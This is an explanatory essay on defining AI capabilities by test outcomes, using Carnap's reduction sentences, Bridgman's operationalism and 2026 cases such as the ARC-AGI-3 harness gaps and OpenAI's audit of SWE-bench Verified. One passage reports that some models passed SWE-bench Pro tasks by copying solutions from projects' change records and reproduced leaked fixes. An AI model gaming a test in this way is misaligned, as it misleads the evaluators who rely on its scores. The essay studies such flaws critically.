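# Defining AI capabilities by observable tests, and the problem of circularity

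## What an operational definition must do

An operational definition defines a term by a test procedure and its outcome. AI evaluators rely on such definitions, openly or tacitly, whenever they say that a system can reason, write software or do research, because they can observe only the system's outputs, not the ability itself. Defining an ability by test outcomes raises a problem that predates computers. The definition may be circular because it uses the notion it was supposed to explain. Or it may allow every possible failure to be explained away, in which case saying that a system has the ability conveys no information.

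Suppose somebody types "What is 23 + 34?" into a language model, a program that continues text, and it correctly answers "57". The example comes from the conditional analysis of model abilities, which explains abilities in terms of what a model would do if it tried. Adding two-digit numbers is about as simple as a capability gets, but the claim that the model can do it covers far more than this one observation. There are 90 two-digit numbers, so there are 8,100 ordered pairs to add, and the exchange tested one of them. A program that always prints "57" would have given the same answer, and it would be right on 38 of the 8,100 pairs (10 + 47, 11 + 46 and so on up to 47 + 10). The claim that the model can add also covers the other 8,099 pairs, the same sum worded differently, and what the model would answer tomorrow. It also seems to hold while the model is switched off.

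### Capability and performance

A capability is what a system can do, while performance is what it does on a given test under given conditions, such as answering "57". A single answer, right or wrong, does not establish whether the system has the capability. A model can miss an item because of an unlucky run, an ambiguous question or software that misreads its answer, so *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failure as an observation and not yet as a diagnosis.

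Researchers do not always distinguish "capability" from "performance". *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) defines a model's "natural capability" on a task as the probability that it succeeds when the experimenters supply none of the intermediate results, then explains this as "natural performance". *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as a measurable behaviour whose average score, over many questions and prompts, stays significantly above a baseline, which makes it a pattern in performance. Yet the same paper separates "latent" capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from "absent" ones, which the model could acquire only through further training. That distinction requires some notion of being able to do a thing without doing it. It is safer to give the two words different meanings from the start, because otherwise nobody could sensibly ask whether test performance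 is a good way to define a capability.

A test item is a question together with a rule for what counts as success, in this case the numbers 23 and 34 and the answer 57. A benchmark is a set collection of items with a scoring rule that turns the results into a number, such as the share of correct answers. Someone has to turn each item into text for the model, and "What is 23 + 34?" is only one way to do it. The model then works on tokens (short pieces of text) and computes a score for every token that might come next. A separate sampling procedure picks one, often with some randomness, so the same question may produce "57" nine times and "56" once. The background conditions are everything besides the question that affects the output: the prompt, the sampling, the time allowed, and any tools. Giving the model a calculator, for instance, changes what a correct answer shows. The claim "it can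 add" specifies almost none of these conditions, but a test has to set them.

### Soluble, fragile, able to add

Philosophers call properties of this kind dispositions. A disposition shows itself only under certain conditions. Sugar, for example, is soluble even when it is dry, but it dissolves only when put in a liquid such as water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions, philosophers usually assume that every disposition has "characteristic manifestations" under some "stimulus conditions", although everyday words like "fragile" and "soluble" specify neither. "Can add two-digit numbers" specifies the manifestation but not the conditions.

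The logical empiricists had particular trouble with such words. They were a movement of philosophers and scientists that flourished in Europe in the 1920s and 30s and, after many members had fled, in the United States in the 40s and 50s. Its centres included the Vienna Circle around Moritz Schlick, with Rudolf Carnap and Otto Neurath among its leaders, and a smaller society in Berlin under Hans Reichenbach (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logical Empiricism*). The movement is also commonly called "logical positivism", a name A. E. Blumberg and Herbert Feigl gave to the Vienna Circle's ideas in 1931 (Passmore 1967, *Logical Positivism*). The members disagreed about a great deal but shared a concern for scientific method, and many wanted to tie every factual claim to possible experience, to separate science from what they called metaphysics. On the strictest version, a factual sentence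 has meaning only if a finite number of observation sentences imply it. Laws of nature fail this test because they cover infinitely many cases, so Carnap and others looked for a more liberal criterion.

"Soluble" is no piece of metaphysics, and chemists can hardly do without it. But nobody sees the solubility of a dry lump of sugar, so an empiricist owes an account of the word in terms of things people do see. The obvious account is that a thing is soluble if it dissolves whenever somebody puts it into water. Carnap (1936), in *Testability and Meaning*, tried this on a wooden match that had burnt up the day before without ever touching water. In the logic he was using, an "if … then" sentence counts as true when its "if" part is false. No one ever put the match into water, so the condition holds of it trivially, and the match comes out soluble, which wood is not. By the same reasoning a language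 model that its developers deleted before anybody asked it a sum would come out able to add. (Carnap's remedy was a partial definition, which applies only to things that have undergone the test.)

The puzzle about "soluble" reflects a broader division in scientific language. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logical positivists divided the vocabulary of science into observation terms, which designate observable things directly, and theoretical terms, which may appear only inside a theory whose rules connect them with observable conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2013) explains "theoretical" in two ways: a term is theoretical if it refers to something nobody observes, such as an electron or a gene, or if it gets its meaning from the laws of a theory, as "force" does from Newton's. "The screen showed 57" is observational, while "the model can add"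 is theoretical, at least by the first explanation. To apply the second, we would need to know which theory supplies the laws.

Carnap called a predicate observable for a person if that person can, under suitable circumstances, decide after a few observations whether it applies. "Red" is observable for someone with normal colour vision, but an electric field of a certain strength is not, because the person would need instruments and would have to check them first. Carnap conceded that observability is a matter of degree and that the line he drew was arbitrary. The Routledge entry reports that critics in the 1960s attacked the whole distinction as untenable.

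Carnap's explanation of "observable" itself contains the words "is able", which refer to the observer's ability. His theory is not circular, because he took "observable" as a basic term and left its definition to psychology. For two-digit sums, the reference to ability is harmless, because almost anyone can check that 57 is right. It is more of a problem when the output is a research report that only a specialist can judge, or when evaluators use a second language model to mark the answers. In those cases, "the answer was correct" already depends on a claim about what some person or system is able to do.

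### Two demands

The defining clause of an operational definition must not use the notion it defines. Carnap's general rule is to begin with terms that are already available and to use only those terms, and terms defined earlier, in each new definition. A reader can then replace a defined word with its defining clause, do the same with the words in that clause, and eventually reach the starting terms. Suppose that "can add two-digit numbers" is to mean "answers at least 95 percent of the 8,100 sums correctly, with this prompt and these settings". The clause can mention sums without breaking the rule, because it relies on the operation of addition and not on the notion being defined, which is a system's ability to add.

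The other demand is that claims made with the term must be open to refutation by observation. A statement's empirical content is what it rules out among possible observations, so a claim that rules out nothing has none. The demand does not apply to the definition itself, which cannot be false because it is a convention and asserts nothing about facts, as Carnap noted of the simplest ways to introduce a new word. It applies to claims such as "This model can add two-digit numbers", which 1,000 wrong answers out of 8,100 would refute under the definition just given.

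Carnap held that observations never conclusively prove or refute a factual sentence and only confirm or disconfirm it to some degree. If an evaluator tries a random 200 of the 8,100 sums and the model gets 150 right, that is strong evidence against the claim, while 189 right, one below the 95 percent mark, is hardly any evidence against it. Carnap also distinguished confirmable sentences, where people know which observations would count for or against them, from testable sentences, where people also know how to set up the test. The claim that a model would give sound advice during an epidemic of some new disease may be confirmable, but no one could ethically start an epidemic to test it. An operational definition needs testability because it must give a procedure that people can carry out.

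Suppose "the model can add" means that there is some possible prompt and setting with which it adds reliably. Success with one prompt would establish this, but no number of failures would rule it out, because there is always another prompt to try. If the claim means that the model adds reliably with every prompt, failure with one prompt would refute it, but no number of successes would establish it. So a definition has to limit which prompts and settings count if tests are to be able to refute a "can" claim.

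Such a claim also can't be tested on its own. "The model can add" implies nothing about what will appear on the screen unless we also assume, for example, that the question was clear and the software read the answer properly. In 1936 the English philosopher A. J. Ayer tried to build a criterion of empirical content on this fact. He proposed that a sentence has empirical content if, together with some other sentence, it implies an observation that the other sentence does not imply alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this criterion admits any sentence. Take "the model has a mathematical soul" and add "if the model has a mathematical soul, the screen will show 57". Together they imply that the screen will show 57, which the second sentence does not imply alone, so the claim about the soul meets the criterion. The added assumptions therefore need some support of their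 own, and evaluators do well to fix them before seeing the result, because otherwise they can rescue any claim by saying that the prompt was unclear.

### Four faults under one name

Critics who call a capability test circular may be making any of four complaints, and answering one often does not answer the others.

Some definitions are circular in the strict sense because the defining clause presupposes the capability. For example, "A system can add if it gives correct sums under suitable conditions" is circular if "suitable conditions" means conditions in which a system that can add will give correct sums. This definition violates both demands, because every wrong sum then counts only as evidence that the conditions were unsuitable. To avoid the circularity, the definition must list the conditions without mentioning the ability to add.

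A capability defined only by a test score can't explain that score, even if the definition is sound. Suppose "can add" means only that a model gets at least 95 percent of a set of sums right. Saying that the model got 97 percent of them right because it can add then only repeats that it met the threshold. For the capability to explain the score and exclude other explanations, such as a leaked answer sheet, "can add" has to mean more than the score.

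The complaint may instead be about how a measure is checked. Percy Bridgman, the physicist behind operationalism (the view that a concept means nothing more than the operations by which people measure it), produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and all the known gauges broke down. He then faced the measurement circle, because he needed the true pressure to check a new gauge and a gauge to find the true pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) also reports his remark that physicists use clocks to establish the basic laws of physics, and trust clocks to tick regularly because of those same laws. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same difficulty in AI evaluation, where the things to be measured are abstract and there are no directly observable, universally agreed scores to compare a measurement with.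 An answer key shows whether 57 is the right sum, but it contains no independent figure for how well the model can add. Social scientists treat this as a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Bridgman's working rule was that a new method should agree with the old one wherever both could be used. This helps, but it gives no assurance about the range where only the new method works.

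Finally, using a test can change the capability it was meant to measure. Developers might notice that their model fails on sums with a carry, such as 27 + 35, train it on more of them, and run the test again. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* describes a procedure of this type, which uses groups of similar failures to choose what training data to add. This loop is causal, and the definition of "can add" may not be circular at all. If the score rises, the model may have learned to carry, which is a real change in the capability. But it may have learned only those particular sums, and then the score no longer indicates how well it would do on the rest of the 8,100. Testing it on sums kept out of the training data can help distinguish the two cases.

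## The capability as the test score

The strictest way to define a capability by a test is to say that having the capability is the same thing as passing the test. "Can add two-digit numbers" would then mean only "gets at least 95 percent of the two-digit sums right". An evaluator who believes that there is more to adding than that would reject the strict view, but could still use the same definition as a stopgap.

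### Length by rod and by light

The best-known statement of this view comes from physics. Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, started from a growing recognition among physicists that they could not understand their experiments without examining their fundamental concepts. One such concept was simultaneity. Before Einstein, physicists assumed they knew what it meant for two distant events to happen at the same time, although nobody had specified how to find out. Einstein's procedure was to send a light beam from each event to the midpoint between them and see whether the beams arrive together. Bridgman thought that if physicists had always paid attention to such procedures, they would never have needed Einstein's revolution. He concluded that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

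Bridgman applied the idea to length. People can use a ruler to measure things of roughly human size that move slowly relative to them. To find the distance to the moon, they have to time a light signal there and back. Beyond the solar system, the reflection would take years to return, so astronomers need longer chains of reasoning. Since the operations differ, Bridgman counted "tactual" and "optical" length as two concepts, which strictly ought to have two names. He also worried that small details of a procedure could matter. To measure a moving street car, somebody has to jump aboard with a metre stick, and only experiment can show whether the way of boarding or the material of the stick affects the result. He allowed scientists to keep one name for two procedures that gave the same numbers wherever both could be used, but only for convenience, since he didn't think this agreement proved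 that they measured the same thing.

Psychology had a slogan of this kind four years earlier, when Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, a 1923 magazine article, that "intelligence is what the tests test". He admitted that this definition was narrow and meant it only as a starting point, "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". He began to extend it in the same article. Psychologists had found that the separate parts of an intelligence test, such as arithmetic and verbal relations, correlate with one another less closely than whole tests do. Boring explained this by saying that each part measures some special ability together with a "common factor", intelligence, and that the special abilities cancel out in the total. He compared this factor to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, so he was unmoved by the complaint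 that the tests penalise people who work slowly but accurately. He thought such people had less power, but other abilities to make up for it.

A factor that explains why scores correlate is more than a score. Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, a history of operationism in psychology, accordingly finds significant differences between Boring's view and Bridgman's. Boring defined intelligence as "the capacity to do well in an intelligence test", which is not circular as a definition of intelligence but leaves "capacity" unexplained. A sleeping person presumably still has that capacity. The same wording can't be used to explain what it is for a system to be able to do something, because the definition would itself contain "able to". The strict proposal therefore has to equate the capability with actually passing the test, which leaves it undetermined whether an untested model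 has the capability.

Defining a capability as a test score avoids a good deal of argument. Nobody has to decide whether a model that gets the sums right "really" adds or merely imitates adding, because the definition doesn't refer to any hidden property the model might lack. Two people who accept the definition can still disagree about whether the software recorded the answers properly, but not about what "can add" means. The definition doesn't use the notion of ability, and a low score refutes the claim that a model can add. American behaviourists welcomed such definitions because they wanted a psychology without introspection. Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, defined hunger by the time since the last feeding.

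### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. A model gets no instructions and must learn how each game works and what its goal is by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. To play, the model needs a harness, which is software that shows it the state of the game, carries out its moves and determines what it can remember between moves.

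In September 2026 the foundation published two sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, on the day it launched. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward whatever notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep using earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter. These two scores come from different settings for reasoning effort, which is how much the model reasons before it acts. When the effort is the same, the Provider Adapter score is still higher, by between about 36 points (at maximum effort) and just over 80 (at low effort).

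| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Under Bridgman's rule, the capabilities measured by the two harnesses should have different names, because the harnesses yield different numbers on the same games. Strictly, each effort setting is also a different procedure, so the table reports twelve capabilities.

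This strictness would have prevented a mistake described in The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. News reports, including the outlet's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7 percent on that same harness.

But twelve unconnected capabilities are hard to work with. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 98.4 percent at both medium and extra-high effort. If the two settings test the same ability, the match suggests that more reasoning made little difference. On the strict view, the match means nothing. L. J. Russell raised this objection in 1928, as Green recounts. If every procedure has its own concept, agreement between a ruler and triangulation is no more significant than a thermometer in someone's mouth and a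 ruler on their chest both reading 37. Even one person using the same ruler in two places would be measuring two different things. Disagreements also lose their significance. With the Standard harness, Astra did worse at low effort than with no reasoning effort, which is surprising only if we expect both scores to reflect the same ability.

OpenAI had already offered an explanation for gaps between harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that this harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced this truncation with compaction, Sol scored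 38.3 percent. The company concluded that much of the model's confusion came from the settings rather than the model itself. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, and it reported only the combined effect of the two changes, so the contribution of each is unclear. Still, its explanation is an ordinary causal hypothesis, and Astra's later gain of almost 36 points at maximum effort fits it.

A strict operationalist can accept all these numbers, and even the generalisation that scores rise when a model keeps its reasoning. But he can't say that the official harness underestimated Sol's capability, because on his view Sol has no capability apart from its test scores.

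ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions and the Provider Adapter harness to see how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it expects a future AGI to solve the games with the Standard harness. That expectation rests on an idea of what such a system should manage without help, which ARC Prize could not have taken from either score. Someone might argue instead that the human testers remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next, so evaluators should let a model do the same. Both positions assume there is an ability that one harness brings out better than the other.

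### Tests that fail correct solutions

SWE-bench Verified is a harder case for the strict proposal because OpenAI, which published the benchmark in 2024, itself concluded that it gives wrong results. The benchmark consists of 500 software problems, each taken from a real issue (a fault report or a request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the repair, and must change the code so that it passes a set of tests the model never sees.

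In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4 percent), or about 16 percent of the whole benchmark. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so many valid repairs failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests also covered two others.

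If the ability to repair software means only passing these tests, nobody could have found any of this. A model that failed because it chose a different function name would, by definition, lack the ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Donald Gillies made the general point in 1972 that if a method of measurement completely defines a concept, the method is automatically valid. Asking about construct validity makes sense only if the concept means more than the method. Even Bridgman described some operations as better than others, but Green objects that he wasn't entitled to, because a digital watch can measure time better than a spring-driven one only if time is more than what the watches show.

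Expert review is a procedure too, so an operationalist could correctly reply that the audit compared two procedures and found that they disagree. But the strict view gives no reason to prefer either procedure, and OpenAI did prefer one. It sided with the engineers and called the tests flawed because they demanded things that the problem description did not.

The tests also err in the opposite direction. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), people who maintain such projects would not have accepted roughly half of the solutions that had passed, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) The solutions came from agents, models that carry out a task in many steps, dating from mid-2024 to mid or late 2025. METR does not infer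 a fundamental limit on the agents' capabilities, because the agents, unlike a human developer, had no chance to revise their work after comments. This caution, too, depends on a difference between what the agents could do and what they did on the test.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reported that about 30 percent of that benchmark's tasks were broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. On the strict view, those models could repair software because they passed. The research institute Epoch AI still has a page for the older benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, but labels it "Flawed". Epoch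 uses 484 of the 500 problems and significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026. If the score were the capability, that upgrade would have replaced the capability with a new one.

### Hempel and systematic import

Carl Hempel, one of the logical empiricists, thought that multiplying concepts in this way would defeat the purpose of science. In 1966 he argued that a scientific concept needs both empirical import, meaning observations that tell people when to apply it, and systematic import, meaning a place in the laws that connect it with other concepts. Suppose an evaluator multiplied the number of sums a model gets right by the number of letters in the model's name. Anyone could measure this quantity exactly, but it would not appear in any law. Hempel pictured science as a network in which concepts are the knots and laws are the threads, and he wanted to keep the network simple. He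 wrote that a separate concept of length or temperature for every method of measurement would be "practically unmanageable" and "theoretically endless".

Scientists also correct their procedures as their theories develop. Michigan Tech's *Operationism*, a set of course notes on Hempel's chapter, gives an operational definition of an acid as a substance that turns blue litmus paper red. Theories sometimes show that such a criterion is only approximately right. If the litmus test were the whole meaning of "acid", chemists who then adopted a better test would have changed the word's meaning. AI evaluators revise their criteria too. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and kept 500, and in 2026 it stopped using those 500. Each time it was trying to measure the same ability better, which is impossible under the strict proposal because a new test would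 define a new ability.

According to the same notes, Hempel also saw that scientists who apply one word on the basis of two procedures are making a factual claim, which may be false, that the procedures agree whenever both can be used. Carnap's partial definitions have a similar consequence. Anyone who says that a model "can repair software" when its work passes hidden tests, or when maintainers accept it, is claiming that the tests and the maintainers agree, and METR's results count against that claim.

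Hempel's criticism is less damaging to AI evaluation than to physics in one respect. Splitting up the concept of length would break up well-established laws, but there are few established laws about what AI systems can do, so an evaluator loses less by dividing "can repair software" into a dozen concepts. But people run these tests to learn about other cases, such as whether a model can safely work on their own code. A score defined only as the result of one test supports no conclusion about those cases. To draw one, people need some generalisation that connects the score with other work, and this connection already gives the score a small amount of systematic import.

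### Operationalism as a rule of method

Few philosophers now defend the view that a concept is identical to its measurement. Bridgman himself conceded in 1938 that his famous sentence was "obviously going too far when taken out of context", and by 1953 he was complaining that he had created a Frankenstein. Even B. F. Skinner, the leading behaviourist, thought that Bridgman's claim "cannot be taken literally", as reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *The Operational Analysis of Psychological Terms*.

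Hasok Chang, the philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on operationalism, thinks part of operationalism can still be defended once people stop treating it as a theory of meaning. He draws on Uljana Feest's studies of psychologists who used operational definitions as provisional tools. Tolman, for instance, defined hunger by hours without food so that he could control it in his experiments, without denying that hunger is a feeling. Such a definition specifies which evidence a researcher will use for now, and later evidence can overturn the definition.

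Chang's main illustration is the English potter Josiah Wedgwood, who wanted to measure the temperature of kilns so hot that mercury vaporised and glass melted. Wedgwood noticed that clay shrank at very high temperatures, and he built a scale by assuming that the shrinkage was proportional to the temperature. When he converted this scale to Fahrenheit, it gave 21,877 degrees for his air furnace. The chemist John Daniell saw that some of the results could not be right, although a strict operationalist would say that Wedgwood had defined a new quantity and could not be wrong about it. The scale put the melting point of silver at four and a half times red heat, but every practical chemist knew that silver melts very soon after it glows bright red, without nearly enough extra fuel or draught to explain such a rise.

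Daniell could make his argument from everyday operations, like feeding a fire and watching silver melt, without a rival thermometer. These operations measure nothing precisely, but they give "temperature" a meaning beyond any one scale. Critics of operationalism, including Gillies, had held that only a theory can show whether two methods measure the same thing. Chang replies that practical operations like these can sometimes show this before there is a theory. Maintainers' decisions about which changes to accept have a similar use in AI evaluation. Maintainers made such decisions long before anyone built a benchmark from them, and the decisions can show that a benchmark is wrong even though nobody has a theory of programming ability.

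Chang also recommends operationalism because it can increase empirical content. When scientists can measure more quantities independently, they can test more claims about how those quantities are related. Bridgman's example was the diameter of the electron. Physicists had calculated it from the equations of electrodynamics, so they could not use it to check whether those equations hold at such small distances. They would have needed another way to measure length at that scale. An evaluator whose only evidence of a capability is one benchmark is in the same position, because no observation could show that the benchmark fails to measure the capability.

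This is a good defence, but it does not support the proposal that the capability is the score, because several independent procedures can provide evidence about one capability only if it is not identical to the result of any of them. Chang keeps the advice to tie concepts to definite procedures and to be careful about extending the concepts to cases where those procedures no longer work. ARC Prize's decision to publish clearly labelled results from both harnesses is consistent with that advice.

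### When a benchmark changes the word

People who deny that a capability is the same thing as a test score may still treat it that way in practice. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, calls this the "circularity problem". First, researchers assume that success on a benchmark shows the broader capability. Developers then optimise their systems for the benchmark. As it becomes the accepted sign of progress, researchers start to think of the capability in terms of the benchmark, and they choose designs and definitions that suit it. Eventually they have no independent idea of the capability to compare the benchmark with.

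Kalaitzidis distinguishes this from contamination, where test questions or answers get into the training data. OpenAI found contamination in SWE-bench Verified alongside the faulty tests. Every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Kalaitzidis also distinguishes the problem he describes from Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops tracking a target once people aim at the measure. In both cases the target stays the same, so people can still point out that a model can't add if it recites leaked sums or copes only with the test's own wording. He fears that they will stop pointing this out because "can add" will come to mean doing well on that test.

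Kalaitzidis supports this with a conceptual argument and one detailed case. In 2026 Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik proposed a design for "autonomous learning", meaning learning that does not depend on human experts to manage the training. They suggested testing the complete system on how many trials it needs to learn a new task compared with people, and how many hours of exposure it needs to acquire language at a child's level. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could do well on both tests without correcting itself in real time through feedback from its environment. In cybernetics, one of the traditions the three researchers draw on, such feedback is considered essential to learning. He would interrupt the feedback and see whether the system's learning suffers.

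The case shows at most that two proposed tests are too weak to support the claim made for them, and only if autonomous learning requires a particular mechanism, which someone who defines learning by its results would deny. It does not show the loop, because the tests are only proposals and Kalaitzidis describes no system that developers have optimised for them. He says that evidence that ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions at least as well as the criteria he derives would count against his method of auditing benchmarks. But whether benchmarks change what words mean is a historical question, and answering it would require tracing how researchers used a word such as "reasoning" before and after a benchmark for it became popular.

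The 2026 cases give Kalaitzidis's argument mixed support. According to The Next Web, OpenAI declared the AGI era on the strength of Astra's 99.9 percent score, which looks like the shift Kalaitzidis describes. But ARC Prize had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it held to that position after Astra's result. OpenAI also criticized a software benchmark that it had built itself. Evaluators could do these things only because they still had an idea of the capability apart from the score. Kalaitzidis has therefore identified a risk and a plausible way for it to come about, but the outcome is not inevitable.

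## Partial definitions by test condition

A test can supply part of a capability's meaning even if the capability is more than a test score. Carnap explained how in *Testability and Meaning* (1936–1937). He had earlier claimed that scientists could define all their terms by what people observe. According to Lutz's *Carnap on empirical significance* (2014), he relaxed this claim because he had come to think that dispositions such as solubility could not be defined this way. He instead proposed a type of sentence that gives a word its meaning in some cases and leaves the other cases open.

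### The burnt match

The definition he rejected is the obvious one, which makes a match soluble if it burnt up without ever touching water. Write T(x, t) for "x goes into water at time t", P(x, t) for "x dissolves at time t" and C(x) for "x is soluble". The definition then reads:

C(x) ≡ for every t, T(x, t) ⊃ P(x, t)

The sign ≡ means "if and only if". The sign ⊃ means the logician's "if … then". A statement of that form is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

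The burnt match is never put into water, so T is false of it at every time. "T ⊃ P" is therefore true of it at every time, and the match counts as soluble. If "insoluble" applies to whatever fails to dissolve whenever it is put into water, the match is also insoluble.

The same letters can describe a test of a language model. Let T mean that the model takes a fixed test, such as all 8,100 two-digit sums with one prompt, let P mean that it gets at least 95 percent of them right, and let C mean that it can add. By definitions of this form, a model that its developers deleted before testing counts as able to add, and as having every other ability defined by a test it never took.

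Hempel discussed the difficulty in 1952 using the word "magnetic", according to the encyclopedia article *Hempel, Carl Gustav (1905–1997)*. The definition he examined calls a thing magnetic at a given time if a small iron object close to it then moves towards it. On the logician's reading of "if", a wooden spoon is magnetic whenever no iron is near it, and stops being magnetic when somebody puts an iron pin beside it. A similar definition of the ability to add would count a model that fails every addition test as able to add whenever it is not being tested.

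Defining C as "T and P", which requires that the test has taken place, does not help, because sugar in an unopened packet would then count as insoluble. Suppose a company has tested six of its ten models on addition, and four passed. Eight of the models can add under the original definition, but only four can under the stricter one. The definitions differ only about the four untested models, and each classifies all four without any evidence. Carnap compared two definitions of this form and thought that neither matched what a scientist wants, which is to leave such cases open until there is some reason to decide them.

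### Reduction sentences

His remedy keeps the same three letters and moves the brackets. The original definition, without the times, is C ≡ (T ⊃ P). The replacement is:

T ⊃ (C ≡ P)

In words, if a model takes the test, it has the capability if and only if it passes. Carnap called this a bilateral reduction sentence because it specifies both when to apply the word and when to withhold it. If a model never takes the test, the sentence is true whether or not the model has the capability, so it doesn't determine which.

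| | Tested and passed | Tested and failed | Never tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| C ≡ (T ⊃ P) | can add | cannot add | can add |
| C ≡ (T and P) | can add | cannot add | cannot add |
| T ⊃ (C ≡ P) | can add | cannot add | undetermined |

The bilateral sentence is a special case of what he called a reduction pair, which has separate conditions for applying the word and for denying it:

T₁ ⊃ (P₁ ⊃ C)

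T₂ ⊃ (F₂ ⊃ not-C)

Here P₁ is a result that shows the capability, and F₂ is a result that shows its absence. If both sentences use the same test, and F₂ is the failure to achieve P₁, the two sentences reduce to the bilateral sentence.

Separate conditions for having and lacking a capability are useful because a failure is often weaker evidence than a success. A lump of sugar won't dissolve in water already saturated with sugar, but it is still soluble. An evaluator might therefore count a model as able to add if it gets at least 190 of 200 unseen sums right with one ordinary prompt, but count it as unable to add only if it gets fewer than 100 right with each of ten different prompts. If a model gets 150 right with every prompt, its ability to add remains undetermined even after thorough testing.

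The conditions must be possible to meet. Carnap gave the example of a test that requires light to travel at 400,000 kilometres per second, which is faster than light can go. Nothing could meet this condition, so a reduction sentence that relied on it would give its word no meaning. The condition that a model answers every addition problem, of any length, is also impossible to meet, since there are infinitely many such problems.

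Unlike a definition, a reduction sentence does not let us replace "can add" with a clause built from T and P in the sentence "This untested model can add". Carnap accepted this limitation because he expected scientists to keep learning about untested cases. A definition settles every case at once, so a scientist who learns more may have to revoke it and write another that contradicts it. With reduction sentences, the scientist can keep the old sentence and add a new one.

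The additions may also be laws of another form. For the match, Carnap suggested the law that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. People have put other pieces of wood in water and found that they do not dissolve, so the burnt match was insoluble, as everybody thought. Carnap held that people discover this law by testing things to which the word already applies, and then decide to keep using the law for things they have not tested.

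Copies of a model are much like bodies of the same substance. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and two copies with the same weights and settings should behave alike apart from the randomness of sampling. If evaluators tested one copy before the developers deleted another, the result settles the question for both. The answer is less clear for a compressed copy, or one that has had some further training. Evaluators can measure how often such copies get the same results as the originals and extend the law as far as those results justify. But if a model has a new design and nobody has tested a related model, its capability stays undetermined, like the solubility of a body whose substance nobody has ever put into water.

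### One test and two

A single bilateral sentence adds no empirical content. Given any complete list of which models underwent the test and which passed, we can make T ⊃ (C ≡ P) true by applying "C" to the models that passed and to no others. The sentence is therefore compatible with every possible list. Carnap reached the same result by a different argument. The sentence requires that no model satisfy both the condition for having C and the condition for lacking it. Here that means no model may both pass and fail the same test, which logic already guarantees.

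This holds if each model takes the test once, or if C is a property that a model has at a particular time. It does not hold for Carnap's sentence about water, where the test happens at a particular time but solubility is permanent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Reconstruction of Scientific Theories* shows that that sentence does have factual content. If a thing dissolves once, the sentence implies that it is soluble, and so will dissolve any other time somebody puts it in water.

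The claim that a capability is permanent and that the test always reveals it is a risky prediction for models. Suppose a model gets each sum right with a probability of 95 percent, and the test has 200 random sums and a pass mark of 190. The model will pass about 58 percent of the time, so two separate runs will give different results almost half the time. A single borderline model like this could refute the claim. An evaluator can avoid this problem by describing only what the model can do at the time of the test, but then the result can't be used to predict what the model can do the next day.

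With two tests, the sentences have factual content even if each model takes each test only once. Suppose that an evaluator introduces "can add" with both of these:

T₁ ⊃ (C ≡ P₁)

T₂ ⊃ (C ≡ P₂)

If a model takes both tests, the first sentence implies that it has C if and only if it passes test 1, and the second implies that it has C if and only if it passes test 2. Together, they imply that no model given both tests passes one and fails the other. This conclusion does not contain the word "can", and anyone can check it against the test results.

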